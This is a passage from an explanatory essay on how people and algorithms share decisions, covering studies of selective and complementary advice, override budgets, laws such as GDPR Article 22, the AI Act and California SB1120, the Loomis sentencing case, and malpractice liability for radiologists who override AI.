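A system can also leave every decision to a person and choose only when to offer advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 members of the public, who each estimated the risk that 50 defendants would break their release conditions. Each participant gave an estimate first. A separate program, trained on other people's estimates, then showed the risk algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that this was closer to the truth than the participant's. It showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases, and its choice to show or withhold it was right in 74%.

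Participants with selective advice had an average Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.230 for those who always saw the algorithm's figure and 0.281 for those who never did (lower is better). The algorithm alone scored about 0.20, so the participants did not improve on it by this measure. They did slightly better than the algorithm on a measure that uses the size of each error without squaring it.

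People also took advice more seriously when they got less of it. They adopted the algorithm's exact figure 74% of the time when advice was selective and 31% when it was constant. Constant advice also led people to drop some of their better estimates. People without advice gave some defendants a risk of zero, and those estimates were better than their average. The algorithm never gave a zero, and participants who always saw its figures almost stopped giving zeros too, while those with selective advice kept doing so.

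Selective advice leads to fewer mistakes overall than constant advice, but more of one kind. If 326 of 1,000 defendants would break their conditions, as in the study's data, people given selective advice would wrongly label about 102 fewer defendants as high-risk, but they would miss about 31 more who would break their conditions. A court that cares mostly about missed offenders might reasonably prefer constant advice. The participants weren't judges, and the program was trained on people much like them, so a court would have to train its own version on its own judges.

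### Recommendations that allow for what the person knows

An algorithm that makes the best decisions on its own may not give the best advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, showed this with a hiring game in which 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. The participants knew the job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Someone using either fact sensibly would decide correctly 76% of the time.

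All the engineers were good, so participants who knew an applicant was an engineer needed no help. The ordinary "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring type E because at least half of all type E applicants were good, but that was true only because the group included engineers. Most of the type E applicants in sales and communications were bad. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of its calculation, so it recommended rejecting type E. Used alone, it would have rejected good engineers, but it was more useful to someone who would hire the engineers anyway. Two other versions gave no recommendation for some types.

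| Advice | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, withheld for some types | 80.1% |

People with the complementary advice did better than either people alone or the best possible algorithm alone, which is true complementarity. In theory the last version should have done best, because a perfectly rational participant using it would have made only one mistake in 25, but it may have been too complicated for real participants.

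The design depends on people ignoring the algorithm when they should. If managers started following it for engineers, their decisions about engineers would get worse. The participants had a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of the algorithm, and they had passed a comprehension test that about 35% of the people who began had failed. Few real managers are so well informed. The designer also has to know what the manager knows and how the manager will react, which may change when the algorithm changes. When the only data come from unassisted decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess recommend concentrating on the cases people get wrong.

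Doctors in the same hospital also ignore advice for different reasons. One may disregard a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that a single score can be close to the best possible for both doctors, provided that they decide when to ignore it by fairly simple rules based on recorded facts. The proof doesn't apply if their reasons come from private information.

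### A limited number of overrides

A clinic could also give its staff a fixed number of overrides and let them choose where to use them. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how a caseworker allocating scarce housing should use a limited number of overrides. The standing rule gives each place to the neediest household, while an override gives it to a household that would benefit more. The best strategy is to use an override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later.

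Suppose the caseworker has one override and two days left. Tomorrow there is a 50% chance that an override would help, with an average gain of 40 nights of stable housing if it does. Saving the override is worth 20 nights, so the caseworker should use it today only if the gain is more than 20. If useful overrides always gain between 30 and 50 nights, the caseworker should take the first opportunity. But if nine in ten gain only 10 nights and one in ten gains 310, the average is still 40, and the caseworker should save the override for the rare big case. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of distributions, the rate at which the caseworker should use overrides depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the gains. Broken-leg cases are rare and the gain from catching one is large, so a clinic worried mainly about those should want its staff to save overrides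 for them.

Unlike real staff, the caseworker in the model knows exactly how much each override would gain. In the model, it is best to use a leftover override on the last day for any gain at all, but in a real office that rule would encourage people to act on hunches. Staff could also run out of overrides before a true broken-leg case arrives. The clinic could prevent that by not counting overrides toward the limit if they are made for reasons it has listed in advance, like Meehl's "stop" items.

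Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers had neither an algorithm nor a formal budget, so the team inferred the rule they usually followed from 34 facts about each household and counted departures from it. The odds of a departure were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. When places in longer-term housing had recently opened up, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the inferred rule. Both patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their discretion, but staffing and the mix of cases could also explain the Monday pattern. The records don't show whether the departures helped anyone.

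### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) considers an algorithm that picks out a few facts from a long file but makes no recommendation. The person who decides can check each fact and combine it with private information, which is harder to do with a single score.

The choice of facts to highlight is itself informative, but only to a reader who knows how they were chosen. Suppose the clinic's software highlights earlier attempts at therapy only when a patient has dropped out before. A therapist who knows this can infer from an empty screen that Jones has never dropped out, while one who doesn't will assume that Jones is as likely to have dropped out as anyone else. Guo and Spiess show that highlighting designed for the first kind of reader can perform arbitrarily badly with the second, and it can also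 be impractical to compute. They recommend designing for readers who take the facts at face value.

They tested this in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated reader had to estimate the price of a home it hadn't seen. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ten, and it also led to less error than showing all 43 facts on file. No people took part, so we don't yet know whether therapists or judges would read highlighted facts in either of the ways the model assumes.

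### Discretion that makes people reveal more

All these designs keep a person in the process for what that person knows. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, gives a different reason: a person's presence can change what other people report. Suppose a lender's applicants know whether they are good or bad risks, and all want as large a loan as possible. If a fixed rule decides every application, their answers may reveal nothing. Now suppose the rule decides only half the applications, giving a full loan to applicants who report being good risks and nothing to those who report being bad ones. A loan officer decides the other half according to what the reports imply.

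If one report got applicants better results than the other, they would all give it. So when applicants give both reports, the officer must exactly cancel out the rule, lending in full to people who report being bad risks and nothing to those who report being good ones. A sensible officer would do that only if every applicant misreported their risk, in which case the officer could still tell exactly which applicants are good risks.

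In this simple version, the rule lends to exactly the wrong people. Iakovlev shows that a better design can guarantee useful reports while leaving only a few decisions to the officer and the rest to the rule. The argument assumes that applicants won't all give the same answer and that they can work out how the officer will read it. This is a theoretical reason to keep some discretion even when the officer predicts no better than the rule, and it needs testing with real applicants.

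### Reasons, reviews and records

Offices can also use ordinary administrative measures, such as requiring a written reason for each override. The evidence for these is mostly indirect. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), a study of student advising at Georgia State University, provides the most useful evidence. In a randomised trial, 520 students had specially trained advisers who used software that flagged students at risk. Their grades and graduation rates improved, although none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit. The advisers recorded what they did in 5,269 meetings by choosing from a list of 20 actions, and added 1,888 comments.

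Schechtman and colleagues applied a version of the test for added expertise. Among students with similar records, five of the 20 adviser actions were related to how the students later did. From this, they estimated that advisers had plausibly used information outside the records in two-thirds of their actions.

But they also proved that such data can never establish expertise when the expert's action may affect the outcome. Suppose advisers send some students to see an instructor, and those students then get poor grades. The advice may have been bad, or the advisers may have correctly spotted students in trouble. The numbers can be the same in both cases, so the advisers' comments matter. In one case, an adviser learned that a student had a medical condition and couldn't walk far, and helped to plan a timetable with classrooms close together. A comment like that shows where the information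 came from, but not whether the action worked.

Written reasons are most useful when they state a fact that someone else can check. Staff can tally reasons like "moving to another state on Tuesday" and perhaps later add them to the formula, which they can't do with "seems unmotivated." They should also write the reason before they know the outcome.

A second reviewer can catch a misread file, but not a bias that both reviewers share. In the bail study, supervisors had to approve the overrides that pretrial officers recommended, yet nearly all of these overrides still favoured detention. The second review is a better check if the reviewer gives an opinion before seeing the first person's. Reviewing a random sample of cases in which nobody overrode the rule would also reveal missed exceptions.

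Recording outcomes makes it possible to keep the tally Meehl wanted and, in principle, to give more freedom to people with better records. But even the bail judges each had too few cases for a court to identify the better judges reliably. It may be more practical to grant override rights by reason instead of by person. One therapist might need 19 years to build up a convincing record of about 190 disagreements. Twenty clinics that each recorded five overrides a year for the same reason, such as three earlier dropouts, would have that many in less than two years. They could then add the reason to the formula if it held up, or stop accepting it if it didn't.

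## What law and liability ask of the person who decides

The law restricts how hospitals, courts and lenders divide decisions between people and rules. Some laws require a person to make the decision, or at least to be able to change it. A person who departs from a rule may also have to defend that choice to a jury.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Where the exception is consent or a contract, the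 person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" is hard to apply when a person takes part in a decision but adds little. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay, and banks then decide whether to lend. One applicant went to court after a bank refused to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. The test, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court was worried about a gap in protection, because a bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated a score, and the agency could have refused to explain it on the ground that it hadn't decided anything.

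So a bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk sign each refusal. But the judgment gives no figure for how much reliance on the score is too much. A loan officer who refuses 95 of 100 low scorers may be copying the score, or may have read all 100 files and found good reasons to refuse 95.

The wording of Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it, but an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, so the final text is still to be negotiated.

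### A duty to make overrides possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case.

This guarantees the power to override but not the skill to use it well. The trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness of automation bias may not help much either.

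The duty hasn't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems, which the National Law Review says includes AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

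A private hospital could therefore keep using an older scan-reading system that doesn't meet Article 14. The exemption also gives the system's maker a reason to avoid major changes. This is unfortunate because updating a rule often does more good than overriding it.

### A risk score at sentencing

American courts have had to decide how judges may use risk scores. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis high on all three risks it measured. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the scores. The two sentences came to 11 years, six of them in prison.

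Loomis argued that he couldn't test the accuracy of a secret formula, and that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected both arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that he could check the answers that went into the score, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and use other facts to argue that the score was wrong. But he still couldn't show that the formula gave a true answer too much weight.

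The court did restrict how judges use the scores:

- A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- They may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
- The report must warn the judge about the tool's weaknesses, including that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin.

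Within those limits, a judge may use a score as one factor in choosing an alternative to prison for a low-risk offender or in setting conditions of supervision. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

One required warning is that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. The dispute over margins of error showed that a judge's own estimate of risk has the same limitation, but reports don't have to include a warning about that.

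Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. This gives a judge whom the score did influence an incentive to list enough other reasons to satisfy the ruling, and an appeal court will have difficulty telling whether the score affected the sentence.

### Who may refuse an insurance claim

Some states go further and reserve certain decisions for a professional. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that judgement. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software used in these reviews also may not base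 its determination solely on data about groups.

The law only partly removes the conflict of interest behind the American Medical Association's objection to automated refusals, because the reviewing physician may work for the insurer. It also can't ensure that the physician thinks hard about each case. A physician who has to review several hundred refusals a day may have as little real control as the junior doctor who approves an insulin dose every ten seconds.

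### Can people do what these laws expect?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that the documents assumed people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the research suggested that people do this badly.

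Green's second criticism is that the rules can do harm even when nobody notices the first problem. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, point to the human who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did make a serious mistake, but senior people had chosen to give them that system.

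The bail studies strongly support Green's first criticism, but Green goes too far in concluding that even meaningful oversight doesn't improve outcomes. Workers at the Allegheny hotline caught many faulty scores, an exception Green mentions, and Vaccaro and colleagues later found that people improved on an AI's results when they were more accurate than the AI. The evidence doesn't justify a law that assumes people can correct either every algorithm or none.

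Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. This is better than requiring a human signature without testing whether it helps. The process would be expensive for a small agency, though several agencies using the same tool could share the cost.

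Some regulators have tried to prevent people from approving an algorithm's decisions without real review by looking at how often they disagree with it. Green cites guidance under which a decision counts as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Under the guidance quoted in the Loomis case, corrections staff were expected to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the score doesn't include.

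How often reviewers override a rule is a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose a rule is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and staff reverse 100 of its decisions. If they find exactly the right 100, they remove every error. If they pick at random, they can expect to correct 10 errors and add 90, so the total rises from 100 to 180. The override rate is 10% either way. A regulator who relied on it could mistake careless overriding for independence, and could see a reviewer who follows Meehl's advice and rarely overrides as a rubber stamp. Regulators would do better to ask whether reviewers have time to read the file, know anything the rule doesn't, and are right when they disagree.

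### Review as a chance to object

The best reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or goes to prison should be able to find out why, point to a missing fact and get an answer from a person with the power to change the decision. People may reasonably regard a decision as more legitimate if they could contest it, even if they lost. The chance to contest a decision is the procedural side of the modest right to individual treatment that remains after the argument about averages.

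Green accepts much of the concern behind this reply, citing Danielle Citron and Reuben Binns. Citron, a legal scholar, warned in 2008 that people often get neither notice of an automated decision nor a real chance to challenge it. Binns argued in 2020 that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

But contestability justifies only some of the reviews these laws require. It is a strong argument for an appeal in which the affected person can speak, but a weak one for having an official silently approve every score, because the person may never learn that the official exists. An official who hears an appeal is also more likely to learn a decisive fact, such as an illness or a mistake in the records, than one who sees only the file the algorithm used.

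Green objects that appeals come after the harm and that many people lack the time or knowledge to make one. Clear notices and free help would reduce that problem but not remove it. Appeals also make the system more lenient overall, because nearly everyone who appeals has lost, and only their cases are corrected. Leniency may be the right choice when the state wants to take away someone's freedom, but legislators should recognise that they are choosing it.

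Having a reviewer isn't enough to make the process legitimate, either. If the reviewer has no time, no access to the reasons and no real authority, the process doesn't protect the people who trust it. The reply to Green therefore supports more demanding review than many of the laws require.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Laws on oversight allow doctors to override an AI, but malpractice suits affect the legal risk of doing so. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public evaluated a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI, and one version involved no AI.

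When the AI had flagged the problem that the radiologist missed, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that they did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, even though the mistake and the harm to the patient were the same. Bernstein warned that radiologists could be worse off after overriding an AI than if they had missed the finding without one.

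Some of the extra blame is reasonable, because an AI's flag is evidence and gives the radiologist more reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Dismissing a flag without a careful look is reckless if half of the flags are real bleeds, but if only one in 50 is real, a good radiologist will have to dismiss most of them. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, so at least some of them seem to have understood this.

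Participants judged hypothetical cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so the percentages don't predict what real juries would do. Bettelheim notes that there are few precedents so far. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages, because the researchers assigned people to the versions at random.

A later experiment by the same team, with 282 participants, varied how many times the radiologist looked at a scan that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after one look, but only 53% did after two. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so participants apparently gave credit for effort. Hospitals could protect their doctors by requiring a second look, but it would take time, and the experiment doesn't show that it would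 help patients.

### Following the AI for protection

A doctor who fears a lawsuit may follow an AI even when overriding it would be better for patients. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and after examining them the radiologist correctly estimates that each has a 3% chance of showing a real bleed. An unnecessary follow-up test does 1 unit of harm, and a missed bleed does 20. Testing all 100 patients would do 97 units of harm and testing none would do 60, so the radiologist should override the AI.

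Now suppose the radiologist also counts the personal harm of being sued, which adds 30 units for each bleed missed after a flag. From the radiologist's point of view, testing nobody now comes to 60 + 90 = 150 units, compared with 97 for testing everyone, so the radiologist orders the tests. By the earlier threshold formula, fear of blame has lowered the probability at which testing seems worthwhile from about 5% to about 2%.

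In this example, the radiologist's judgement is correct and the override is justified, but the radiologist doesn't make it, for reasons that don't depend on trusting the AI. Someone looking at the hospital's records would see only that the radiologist agreed with the AI, and might attribute this to automation bias. More training in how to evaluate AI wouldn't change the decision.

Good overrides also rarely reach court, because a patient who avoids a needless test has no reason to sue. Like the bail judges Albright studied, clinicians are blamed mainly for mistaken overrides.

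Following the AI doesn't fully protect doctors from liability. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. The legal pressure to follow the AI also depends on what it recommends. If it flags something, following it means ordering another test, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. If it finds nothing, a doctor who still has doubts can order the test anyway to guard against a suit. Liability may therefore lead doctors to order more tests overall, not just to follow the AI more often. Bernstein has raised this concern about "defensive medicine", which adds to costs and to patients' anxiety.

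In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure would help with the problem in the mock-jury study, because a court can tell jurors a product's error rate only if someone has published it.

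The liability shield could make defensive deference worse if it protects doctors who follow a wrong recommendation but not those who mistakenly override a right one, because following the AI would then be even safer legally. A shield that covered both would avoid this, but it might also protect doctors who hadn't looked at the scan. Legislators could limit it to doctors who examined the case and recorded a specific reason for their decision at the time, whether or not they followed the AI.
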